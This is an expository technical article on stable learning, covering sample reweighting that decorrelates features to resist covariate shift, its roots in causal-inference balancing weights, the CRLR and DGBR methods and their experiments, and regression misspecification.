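# Stable learning: reweighting training samples so that input features become independent

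## Spurious correlation, covariate shift and sample weights

Stable learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a predictor on data from one source so that it also predicts well on data from other sources. The methods give each training example a sample weight, a non-negative number that multiplies the example's contribution to the training loss. They choose the weights to make the input features statistically independent, or nearly so, in the weighted data. An ordinary model, such as a linear regression or a neural network, then learns from the weighted examples. This is meant to make the model rely less on patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere.

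Peng Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University, including Kun Kuang, Zheyan Shen and Xingxuan Zhang, developed stable learning from 2018 on with the economist Susan Athey of Stanford University. Shen, Cui, Kuang and Bo Li had posed the underlying problem, learning from data with an unknown selection bias, in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (2017). In a 2022 Perspective article, Cui and Athey observe that most researchers treat causal inference as a separate strand that extends machine learning beyond prediction to intervention and decisions. They argue that causal ideas can also improve prediction wherever stability, explainability or fairness matters, and they present stable learning as a way to bring together the careful modelling of causal inference and the black-box methods of machine learning.

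### How a correlation between features reaches the label

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier trained on photographs in which most of the dogs are in water. The visual features of dogs and water then tend to occur together, so the label "dog" is correlated with water as well as with the dog's features. Water has no bearing on whether an animal is a dog, and it is correlated with the label only because its features are correlated with the dog's. A classifier that relies on water will miss dogs on dry land and may mistake a cat in water for a dog.

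A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the function the model should learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network that learns the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, from data that also contain a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it.

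*Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, Cui and Zhang's tutorial at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes correlations to causation, confounding or sample selection. Summer raises ice-cream sales, for example, and that correlation is causal and stable. Confounding occurs when a third variable affects two others, as when income affects both which financial products a bank offers someone and whether that person accepts. The correlation between dogs and grass, or dogs and water, comes from sample selection, because it depends on which photographs are chosen for the collection. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) adds a fourth mechanism, in which the label itself generates the misleading feature. Such a feature carries information about the label that may not be in any other feature.

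### Environments and covariate shift

An environment is one joint distribution of features and outcome, such as the distribution for the patients of one hospital or the residents of one state. Cui and Zhang's tutorial gives the example of a model trained to predict cancer survival from the records of a city hospital, where patients with higher incomes survive more often. At a university hospital, survival is much less related to income, so a model that relies on income will predict badly there.

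Two environments can differ in the distribution of the features, in the way the outcome depends on the features, or in both. Covariate shift is a change of the features alone ("covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input variable). Writing $X$ for the features, $Y$ for the outcome, and "tr" and "te" for training and test,

$$P^{\text{te}}(X,Y)=P^{\text{te}}(X)\,P^{\text{tr}}(Y\mid X).$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photos and then tested only on cartoons. The inputs change, but the labelling rule does not, because a cartoon dog is still a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that training and test distributions cover the same range of feature values. The cartoons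 might not meet that condition, but dogs on dry land do as long as a few appear in the training set.

Stable learning addresses covariate shift but not changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. How much this limitation matters depends on the kind of data. In computer vision, covariate shift is the main kind of shift because people label images consistently, according to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024). In tabular data, $P(Y\mid X)$ often changes too, because relevant variables are missing. The hospital example could involve either kind of shift. If the records list each patient's treatment, and income matters only through treatment, then the hospitals may differ only in how income and treatment are related, which is covariate shift. If the records omit treatment, income is a proxy for it at one hospital but not at the other, so the relation between the recorded features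 and survival differs between the hospitals.

### Stable features, unstable features and misspecification

The methods assume that the features divide into two groups. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, give the ears, noses and whiskers of cats as examples of stable features, $S$: they bear on the outcome in the same way wherever someone takes the picture. The remaining features are the unstable ones, $V$. They may be correlated with $S$ or with the outcome, and the correlation may vary from one environment to the next, but they add nothing once $S$ is known. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, state the assumption for expected outcomes. In every environment,

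$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,V=v]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]=f(s),$$

with the same function $f$ throughout. The smallest set of features that gives the same expected outcome as all the features together is what Xu and colleagues call the minimal stable variable set.

Under this assumption, a model that learned $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ exactly would have learned $f(S)$, would ignore $V$, and would be right in every environment. Covariate shift causes errors because real models are misspecified, meaning that even the best model in the chosen class differs from the true relation. In the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues, this happens when an analyst fits a linear regression but the outcome also depends on a nonlinear term, such as the product of two stable features. An unstable feature correlated with the missing term can then receive a nonzero coefficient because it acts as a proxy for that term. *Stable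 Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes misspecification more generally. It models the outcome as a linear function of the features plus noise plus an error $b(x)$, and assumes only that the size of $b(x)$ never exceeds some small bound $\delta$.

In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that covariate shift affects the learning of parameters only when the model is too simple to express the target. This suggests using a richer model, but they point out that very complex models have huge variance, meaning that their fit changes a great deal from one sample to another. In practice, an analyst has to settle for a model of moderate complexity and accept some misspecification.

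### Weighted losses and importance weighting

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples. A weighted version minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1,$$

where $f$ is now the model and $L$ measures its error on one example. A weight of 2 has the same effect on this sum as a second copy of the example. With unlimited data, training with weights $w(x)$ is equivalent to unweighted training on the weighted distribution $\tilde P_w(X,Y)=w(X)P^{\text{tr}}(X,Y)$. Because the weights depend on the features only, they change how often each combination of features occurs and leave $P(Y\mid X)$ untouched. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) contains a formal statement of this fact and uses it to manufacture artificial environments from a single dataset. Weights cannot supply a combination of features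 that the data lack.

The classical use of such weights is importance weighting, which Shimodaira introduced for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Sample surveys were one motivation: the people who answer a survey differ from the population it is meant to describe. The weight is a density ratio, the probability of a point under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. The training density then cancels:

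$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}\!\left[\frac{p^{\text{te}}(X)}{p^{\text{tr}}(X)}\,L\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[L].$$

Given enough data, minimising the weighted training loss therefore amounts to minimising the test loss. Shimodaira showed that this ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model as the sample grows, while equal weights are best for a correctly specified model. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between the two.

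Importance weighting requires $p^{\text{te}}$, or at least a sample of test inputs from which to estimate the ratio. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have such a sample, but the developer who trains the model once and sells it to many hospitals does not.

### Reweighting without a target

Several other approaches need no test data but have other limitations. Domain generalization and invariant learning look for relations that hold across several training environments. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* that these methods usually need labels for the environment each example came from, and Kuang and colleagues (2018) argue that they cannot correct for a kind of shift that never occurs among the training environments. Distributionally robust optimization prepares for the worst distribution within some distance of the training distribution,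 which tends to make its models overly pessimistic. Real training data are often a mixture of unrecorded sources, a condition that *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) calls latent heterogeneity. Stable learning is meant for this case, where there is one training set, no environment labels and no knowledge of the test distribution.

With no test distribution to aim at, the proposal is to aim at one in which the features are independent, so that their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions. For $p$ features with values $x_1,\dots,x_p$, one set of weights that achieves this is

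$$w(x)=\frac{\prod_{j=1}^{p}P^{\text{tr}}(x_j)}{P^{\text{tr}}(x)}.$$

This is also a density ratio, but its numerator and denominator both come from the training data. A made-up set of 100 photographs shows the difference from importance weighting. It has 50 photographs of dogs, mostly in water, and 50 of cats, mostly on land. The importance weights in the table assume that the test photographs are known to have the opposite pattern, with 10 dogs in water and 40 on land, and 40 cats in water and 10 on land.

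| Photograph | Number in training | Importance weight for the reversed test set | Weight for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in water | 40 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Dog on land | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cat in water | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cat on land | 40 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Without weights, 80% of the photographs with water show a dog, so water is a good predictor of a dog. The importance weights lower this share to 20%, which suits that test set but would be misleading on another. The independence weights make each kind of photograph count as 25 examples, so dogs appear in half of the weighted photographs with water, and water no longer helps predict a dog.

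The same thing happens in general, provided the division into $S$ and $V$ holds for the outcome's whole distribution, as the 2018 paper assumes, and not only for its average. For discrete features, the probability of an outcome given the unstable features in the weighted data is

$$P(y\mid v)=\sum_s P(y\mid s,v)\,P(s\mid v)=\sum_s P(y\mid s)\,P(s)=P(y).$$

The assumption about $V$ allows $P(y\mid s)$ to replace $P(y\mid s,v)$, and independence allows $P(s)$ to replace $P(s\mid v)$. The outcome is then no longer associated with $V$, and its dependence on $S$ is unchanged. More than one set of weights can make the features independent. For yes-or-no features, Kuang and colleagues use weights proportional to $1/P(x)$, which make every combination of features equally common. In the photograph example, these weights match the last column of the table. Both methods fail if some combination never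 occurs, because there is no example of it to reweight.

Only the correlations between stable and unstable features do harm here, and an analyst who knew which features were stable could remove just those correlations. Zhang and colleagues call decorrelating all features a conservative solution because this information is unavailable. Its drawback is that it also removes harmless correlations among the stable features. The idea of treating every feature alike grew out of balancing weights in causal inference, which make two groups comparable to isolate the effect of one chosen variable.

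Many of the algorithms aim at something weaker than independence. Decorrelation makes the covariance between features zero, which rules out a linear relation and may leave others in place. Let $A$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and let $B=A^2$. Their covariance is zero, although $A$ determines $B$ completely. The 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues describes independence through a condition on all powers of the two variables,

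$$\mathbb{E}[A^aB^b]=\mathbb{E}[A^a]\,\mathbb{E}[B^b]\quad\text{for all whole numbers } a,b\ge 1,$$

and decorrelation checks it for $a=b=1$ only. In the example the condition already fails at $a=2$, $b=1$, where the left side is 2/3 and the right side 4/9. For two yes-or-no features, such as dog and water, the distinction vanishes and zero covariance is independence. For continuous features it can decide whether the weights remove the spurious correlation at all.

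### Measuring stability

A single test score cannot show whether a predictor is stable, so Kuang and colleagues introduced two measures in 2018 that later work on stable learning took over. Both require a set $\mathcal{E}$ of test environments, with $|\mathcal{E}|$ members. Average_Error is the mean error over them, and Stability_Error is the standard deviation of the error:

$$\text{Average\_Error}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\text{Error}(D^e),$$

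$$\text{Stability\_Error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\big(\text{Error}(D^e)-\text{Average\_Error}\big)^2}.$$

Here $D^e$ is the dataset from environment $e$. In regression the error is usually the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Kuang and colleagues define the stable prediction problem as learning from one environment a model for which both measures are small.

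A model with errors of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 in three hospitals has an Average_Error of 0.20 and a Stability_Error of about 0.17. A second model with errors of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24 has a slightly worse Average_Error, 0.22, but a Stability_Error of 0.02. Which model is better depends on whether an error of 0.40 in the third hospital is tolerable. Stability_Error means little by itself, since a model that is equally bad everywhere scores zero. Both measures also depend on which environments the experimenter chose to include, and a test set dominated by data like the training data will favour a model that exploits the training correlations. Kuang and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that their weighted regression may do worse than standard methods on data like the training data. They accept that loss to get better predictions where the distribution has shifted.

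## Balancing weights in causal inference and their extension to every feature

The sample weights in stable learning come from research on treatment effects. Researchers in that field study how a treatment, such as a vaccine or a training course, affects an outcome, often when the treatment was not assigned at random. People who take the treatment then differ from those who do not in age, income, health and many other ways, so a plain comparison of the two groups mixes the effects of these differences with the effect of the treatment. Balancing weights make the groups alike before researchers compare them.

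### The effect of one treatment

Let $T$ be 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one, called a control. Each person has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it, and the data contain only one of them. The average treatment effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]$. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, set out the conditions under which data without random assignment can reveal it:

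$$\big(Y(1),Y(0)\big)\perp T\mid X,\qquad 0<P(T=1\mid X=x)<1.$$

The condition on the left means that, among people with the same recorded covariates $X$, treatment is as good as random. It rules out unobserved confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the treatment and the outcome. No test on the data can confirm this condition. The condition on the right, known as overlap or positivity, requires that every kind of person have some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated.

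Rosenbaum and Rubin called the probability $e(x)=P(T=1\mid X=x)$ the propensity score. They proved that treated people and controls with the same score have the same distribution of covariates, so a single number can replace a long list of covariates. They used the score for matching, grouping and regression adjustment. In *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, Hainmueller (2012) credits weighting by the inverse of the score to Hirano and Imbens (2001) and Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003). The method resembles an older survey practice of weighting each respondent by the inverse of their probability of being sampled.

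Cui and Zhang's tutorial works through an example with three types of people. A treated person gets the weight $1/e(x)$, and a control gets the weight $1/(1-e(x))$.

| Type | Propensity | Treated | Controls | Treated, weighted | Controls, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0.2 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 40 |

Before weighting, type C makes up 18% of the treated group and 58% of the controls. Afterwards it makes up 40% of each, as it does in the whole population. The same calculation works for averages. Since $TY=T\,Y(1)$, and since $T$ and $Y(1)$ are independent given $X$,

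$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{TY}{e(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e(X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid X]}{e(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)].$$

In practice nobody knows $e(x)$, so analysts usually estimate it with a logistic regression of the treatment on the covariates. If that regression has the wrong form, the weights may leave the groups unbalanced. Analysts therefore fit a model, check the balance, change the model and check again. Hainmueller calls this cycle tedious and says it often ends with poor balance. Small estimation errors also matter a great deal when $e(x)$ is near 0 or 1, because the weight divides by a number close to zero.

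### Choosing weights for balance directly

Entropy balancing, Hainmueller's alternative, skips the propensity model. The analyst lists the averages that should agree between the groups, and an algorithm finds weights for the controls that make them agree exactly. With $\bar x_t$ for the average covariates of the treated group, the simplest version solves

$$\min_{w}\sum_{i:T_i=0}w_i\log w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i:T_i=0}w_ix_i=\bar x_t,\quad\sum_{i:T_i=0}w_i=1,\quad w_i\ge 0.$$

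Many sets of weights may satisfy the constraints, and minimizing the objective gives the set closest to equal weights. Suppose 60% of the treated people smoke but only 30% of the controls do. Relative to an average weight of 1, each control who smokes then gets a weight of 2, and each of the other controls gets about 0.57. The analyst can also balance squares and products of covariates, which brings the two distributions closer than matching averages alone. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Hainmueller's algorithm solves it within seconds on moderately large datasets, provided a solution exists.

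With more covariates than controls, exact balance is generally impossible. Yet long lists of covariates are attractive. In a study of flu vaccines and hospital admissions, detailed medical histories make the assumption of no unobserved confounders more believable than age and sex alone. Athey, Imbens and Wager (2016), in *Approximate Residual Balancing*, addressed this case for outcomes that depend linearly on the covariates, with coefficients $\beta$ among the controls. For such outcomes, matching averages is all that balance has to achieve. The weighted average outcome of the controls misses its target by

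$$\Big(\sum_{i:T_i=0}w_ix_i-\bar x_t\Big)\cdot\beta+\sum_{i:T_i=0}w_i\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The error on the left disappears when the averages match, whatever the propensity scores are. The one on the right grows with the sum of the squared weights.

Their method first estimates $\beta$ by a regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero, such as the lasso. It then applies the weights to the regression's residuals, the part of the outcomes that the regression failed to predict. The imbalance now multiplies the regression's error $\beta-\hat\beta$ instead of $\beta$ itself, so a moderately good regression and moderately good balance together give a small error. The weights minimise

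$$(1-\zeta)\sum_{i:T_i=0}w_i^2+\zeta\,\Big\|\bar x_t-\sum_{i:T_i=0}w_ix_i\Big\|_\infty^2,$$

where the second term is the square of the largest imbalance in any covariate and $\zeta$, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off. The weights sum to 1, are never negative, and have an upper limit. The method still needs overlap, and its guarantees hold only if a linear model with few important coefficients describes the outcome. *Residual Balancing for Non-Linear Outcome Models in High Dimensions* (2025) takes up the case of nonlinear outcomes.

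### Treatments that vary by degree

A continuous treatment, such as a dose, does not divide the samples into two groups to compare. *Covariate Balancing Propensity Score for a Continuous Treatment* (Fong, Hazlett and Imai, 2018) discusses a study of whether political advertisements raise campaign donations. The number of advertisements per zip code ranged from 0 to 22,380. The original analysts counted a zip code as treated if it received more than 1,000, which put 5,230 of the 16,265 zip codes in the treated group. This grouping discards information, and balance between the two groups does not guarantee that the covariates are unrelated to the actual number of advertisements.

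Fong and colleagues use the weight

$$w=\frac{f(T)}{f(T\mid X)}=\frac{f(T)\,f(X)}{f(T,X)},$$

where $f$ denotes a probability density. The right-hand form is the independence weight from the previous section, with the treatment on one side and all the covariates together on the other. Since densities are hard to estimate, one version of their method chooses the weights directly and requires zero weighted correlation between the treatment and each covariate. That is decorrelation, applied to one variable at a time. Their optimisation problem is not generally convex, so the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* removes the same correlations by solving a convex problem.

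### Every feature as a treatment

In all these methods, the analyst starts by choosing a treatment. In a prediction problem with dozens of features, nobody knows which ones matter, and each may be correlated with the others. Kuang and colleagues (2018) therefore treat each feature in turn as the treatment and all the others as possible confounders. Separate weights for each feature would produce as many weighted datasets as features, but a predictor is trained on a single dataset. They therefore look for one set of weights that works for every feature, an approach called global balancing.

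The 2018 method assumes yes-or-no features. For feature $j$, it compares the weighted averages of the other features between the examples that have feature $j$ and those that lack it. The balancing loss adds up the squared differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{\sum_i w_i x_{ij}\,x_{i,-j}}{\sum_i w_i x_{ij}}-\frac{\sum_i w_i(1-x_{ij})\,x_{i,-j}}{\sum_i w_i(1-x_{ij})}\right\|_2^2.$$

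Here $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of example $i$, and $x_{i,-j}$ is the list of that example's other features. In the photograph example, the loss term for "dog" compares how often water appears with dogs and with cats, and the term for "water" compares how often dogs appear in water and on land.

This loss is closely related to covariance. If $q_j$ is the weighted share of examples that have feature $j$, the difference for a pair of features $j$ and $k$ equals

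$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_w(X_j,X_k)}{q_j(1-q_j)}.$$

The loss is therefore zero exactly when every pair of features has zero covariance in the weighted data. Later methods for continuous features penalise the covariances directly.

Kuang and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if, for every feature $j$ and all values of the others,

$$0<P(X_j=1\mid X_{-j})<1.$$

This is the overlap condition of causal inference, imposed on all features at once. It implies that each of the $2^p$ combinations of features has a positive probability. With enough data, the weights $1/P(x)$ from the previous section then balance the features. Any other feature has a weighted average of 1/2 both among examples with feature $j$ and among those without it, so the difference is zero.

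A dataset of realistic size will not contain every combination of feature values. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations, so 4,000 examples can cover at most 0.4% of them. Kuang and colleagues call overlap a strong assumption and bound the worst imbalance that missing combinations can cause. Once half the combinations are missing, the bound is uninformative because it reaches 1, the largest imbalance possible. Balancing pairs of features is much easier because twenty features form only 190 pairs, and 4,000 examples provide 4,000 weights to adjust.

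However, balancing every pair does not make the features jointly independent. Let $A$ and $B$ be stable features whose four combinations are equally common, and let the outcome be 1 when exactly one of them is present. Let an unstable feature $V$ agree with the outcome in 80% of the examples for each combination of $A$ and $B$. Then $V$ is uncorrelated with $A$ and with $B$, so equal weights already make the balancing loss zero, even though $V$ still predicts the outcome. The weights $1/P(x)$ would make $V$ useless, but they do not lower the loss. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding products of features to the averages that the weights must balance. In this example, equal weights would then no longer give zero loss, because $A$ and $B$ occur together in 40% of the examples without $V$ and in 10% of those with it.

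### From an effect to a prediction

Causal methods need to balance the confounders against only one treatment, so they can leave the confounders correlated with each other. Global balancing has to remove those correlations too, which constrains the weights further and usually makes them more uneven, and this increases the variance of the estimates. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Inference*, list limited overlap as an open problem even for a single treatment, especially with many covariates, because an effect can be estimated only where the groups overlap.

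The assumption about unobserved confounders also changes when the goal is prediction. Someone deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug does, and a hidden confounder can make the answer wrong. Prediction requires only that the relation between features and outcome stay the same across environments, so a hidden cause does no harm if its connection to the recorded features never changes. The 2018 paper still assumes that there are no unobserved confounders and calls the stable features causal. By 2019, Cui and Zhang were presenting a more direct argument, in which reweighting makes the features independent and independence makes predictions stable, without identifying causes. This argument is easier to defend because global balancing takes each feature as a treatment and may balance some of that feature's own consequences, whereas Rosenbaum and Rubin's covariates are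 all measured before treatment. A feature's coefficient therefore need not be its full causal effect, though it may still be useful for prediction.

Prediction also requires more than an average effect. If a feature raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others, its average effect may be near zero even though the feature matters for everyone. Balancing weights do not supply this interaction, so the prediction model has to represent it.

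### Causally Regularized Logistic Regression

*Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* combines the balancing loss with logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The method, Causally Regularized Logistic Regression (CRLR), minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-2y_i)\,x_i\cdot\beta}\big)+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}}(w)+R(w,\beta)$$

over the coefficients $\beta$ and the non-negative weights $w$ together. The leading sum is the weighted prediction loss, and $\lambda_1$ sets how strongly the method favours balance. The remaining part, $R$, penalises the squares of the weights, which discourages very uneven ones, and both the squares and the absolute sizes of the coefficients, which keeps them small. It also holds the sum of the weights close to 1, so that they cannot all become zero. Weights that sum to 1 instead of averaging 1 differ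 only in scale. The algorithm alternates between updating $\beta$ with the weights fixed and updating the weights with $\beta$ fixed. The Global Balancing Regression of Kuang and colleagues has the same objective.

Unlike the causal methods, joint training lets the labels influence the weights. Entropy balancing chooses its weights without using the outcomes, and Hainmueller quotes a rule that any matching method is acceptable "so long as we do not consult Y". In CRLR, the weights also multiply the prediction loss, so the algorithm can reduce its objective by giving less weight to examples that it predicts badly. In the photograph example, those are the dogs on land, which balancing needs to weight more heavily. Because the weights depend on the labels as well as the features, reweighting is no longer strictly guaranteed to leave $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged. A large $\lambda_1$ limits the labels'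 effect on the weights.

Shen and colleagues tested CRLR on photographs of ten categories from the YFCC100M collection, each divided into five contexts. For dogs, the contexts were grass, beach, car, sea and snow. They trained on three contexts, with about two thirds of the images from one of them, tuned the settings on the fourth and tested on the fifth. The features were counts of small visual patterns, not the output of a neural network. They left out convolutional networks because there were too few images to train one from scratch, and because the training data of pretrained networks would already have included almost every context.

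CRLR had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten categories. Its average accuracy over all ten was 69.7%, against 65.6% for ordinary logistic regression. Much of the gain came from dogs, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 72.7%. Without dogs, the average advantage falls to 2.8 percentage points. The training and test images also differed most for dogs, which fits the theory. Among the five most important features for each category, most of CRLR's were on the object itself, such as a dog's nose or fur, while many of logistic regression's were in the background.

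A second experiment used Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources. Training on one source and testing on another gave twelve combinations. CRLR averaged 89.5%, compared with 81.0% for plain logistic regression. But logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients, which CRLR also has, reached 88.8%, so most of the improvement probably comes from the penalty rather than from balancing. The same penalty did not help on the YFCC100M photographs, so it cannot explain the gain for dogs.

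Shen and colleagues also compared CRLR with a two-step method that selects features by causal balancing and then fits a logistic regression. The two-step method did worse on average in both image experiments, which they take as evidence for joint training. But it also discards features outright, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. A fairer test would be to learn the global weights first and then fit the same regression with them.

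### Deep Global Balancing Regression

Kuang and colleagues add an autoencoder to handle larger numbers of features and nonlinear relations. An autoencoder is a neural network in two parts: an encoder compresses the features into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original features from that list. Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR) trains three things together:

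- the autoencoder, by penalising its weighted reconstruction error;
- the sample weights, by balancing the encoded version of the other features between examples with and without feature $j$, for every $j$;
- a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the encoded features, using the sample weights.

The algorithm sets feature $j$ to zero and encodes the rest. A shorter code leaves fewer averages to balance. Kuang and colleagues argue that it also makes overlap easier to satisfy. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem that some mapping to fewer dimensions nearly preserves the distances between points. The lemma does not show that a trained autoencoder finds such a mapping, or that balancing the code balances the original features.

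They also bound the expected loss of the trained model when balance is imperfect. Besides the loss of the best available model, the bound contains a term for the complexity of the network, a term that shrinks as the sample grows, and a term proportional to

$$\sum_x\Big|\tilde P(x)-\prod_{j=1}^{p}\tilde P(x_j)\Big|,$$

where $\tilde P$ is the weighted distribution. This sum measures how far the weighted features are from joint independence. The bound applies to one distribution, in which the features are independent and each keeps its weighted frequency. It does not directly limit the error in a new hospital or a new age group.

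The synthetic experiments used 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 training examples with 20, 40 or 80 yes-or-no features, 40% of them stable. The outcome depended on some stable features individually and on products of others. Unstable features were independent of the stable ones in one version, consequences of them in another and causes of them in a third. To create a spurious correlation, Kuang and colleagues kept an example with probability $r$ if its unstable features agreed with the outcome and with probability $1-r$ otherwise. They trained with $r$ at 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 and tested across a range of values of $r$.

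Logistic regression became unstable as $r$ changed, with or without an autoencoder. Balancing made both versions more stable, and DGBR had the lowest and steadiest errors. Its advantage was greatest when there were few examples relative to the number of features. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing examples by their outcome breaks the assumption that unstable features add no information about the outcome once the stable ones are known. They therefore ran further experiments in which selection depended only on the stable and unstable features, so that the assumption held, and the methods ranked in the same order.

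With 2,000 examples and 20 features, strengthening the balancing term at first lowered both Average_Error and Stability_Error. Beyond a certain point, Stability_Error kept falling but Average_Error slowly rose. Kuang and colleagues chose the settings by minimising Average_Error plus five times Stability_Error on validation sets resampled from the training data. The resampling changed the distribution of features that seemed to have little effect after balancing. The tuning therefore depends on an early guess about which features are unstable, and a poor guess may lead to poor settings.

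For real data, they used 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes that WeChat users gave an advertisement for Longchamp handbags in September 2015. The features included age, gender, number of friends and type of phone. They converted each feature to yes or no and kept only those present in 20% to 80% of users, to make overlap more plausible. This removes rare features but cannot ensure that every combination occurs. In one test, they created environments by biased selection on four features unrelated to the outcome, and DGBR again gave the most stable predictions.

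A test on age groups is closer to a shift that might occur in practice. The models learned from users in their twenties, then predicted the responses of users in that group and of users in their thirties, forties, and fifties or older. DGBR was about as accurate as the other methods on users in their twenties and the most accurate on the three older groups. But its errors varied more between groups than those of the other methods, so its Stability_Error was worse. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how often each age group liked the advertisement. When they resampled the data so that 13.8% of users in every group had clicked "like", the rate in the whole dataset, DGBR performed best. That adjustment requires the test users' responses, which a company would not have when making predictions. The lower errors on the three older groups are better evidence for the method because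 they needed no adjustment.

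## How correlated features mislead a simplified regression

Removing the correlations between features is worthwhile only if they do harm, and in a correctly specified regression they do no lasting harm. Suppose the outcome really is a linear function of the stable features plus noise, and an analyst fits a linear regression to all the features, stable and unstable. With the features in a matrix $X$, the true coefficients in $\beta$ and the noise in $\varepsilon$, least squares gives

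$$\hat\beta=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y=\beta+(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon.$$

The entries of $\beta$ for the unstable features are zero, and the noise term averages zero. A strong correlation between $S$ and $V$ makes the estimates erratic in a small sample, but the coefficients on $V$ converge to zero as the data grow, unless $V$ is an exact linear function of $S$. In that case, no amount of data can separate them.

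Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, test whether a model has learned to rely on spurious features. They replace the stable features of each example with those of an unrelated example, leave the spurious features in place, and measure the covariance between the model's prediction and the original label. Any covariance must come from the spurious features. They prove that it is zero on average for a correctly specified linear regression without a penalty. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows more generally that, for a large set of correctly specified problems, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data alone is as accurate on the shifted distribution as any method can be, up to a constant factor. Importance weighting needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

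### Fitting a line to a curve

When a linear model is misspecified, least squares finds the best linear approximation, which depends on where the data lie. Let $Y=X^2$. If $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If $X$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the slope is 3, although the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is the same.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the features exactly when the true mean is nonlinear. They also point out that almost any curve looks straight over a narrow range, so a regression can pass every check on the training data and still be badly misspecified for a wider population.

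With several features, the coefficients also depend on how the features are correlated. These correlations let an unstable feature act as a proxy for a term the model omits.

### The omitted-term formula

Kuang and colleagues derived the size of this effect in their 2020 paper by splitting the true relation into a linear part and an omitted part $g(S)$:

$$Y=S\beta_S+g(S)+V\beta_V+\varepsilon,\qquad \beta_V=0.$$

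The analyst leaves out $g(S)$ and regresses $Y$ on $S$ and $V$. For one stable and one unstable feature, each with mean zero, the least-squares coefficients with unlimited data satisfy

$$\hat\beta_V=\frac{\mathbb{E}[V\,g(S)]}{\mathbb{E}[V^2]}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[VS]}{\mathbb{E}[V^2]}\,(\beta_S-\hat\beta_S),$$

$$\hat\beta_S=\beta_S+\frac{\mathbb{E}[S\,g(S)]}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[SV]}{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}\,\hat\beta_V.$$

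With more features, matrices replace these averages. An unstable feature gets a nonzero coefficient directly if it is correlated with the omitted term, and can get one indirectly if it is correlated with a stable feature whose own coefficient is wrong. Making the features independent prevents this. If $V$ is independent of $S$, both $\mathbb{E}[V\,g(S)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[VS]$ are zero, so $\hat\beta_V$ is zero whatever function of $S$ the analyst left out.

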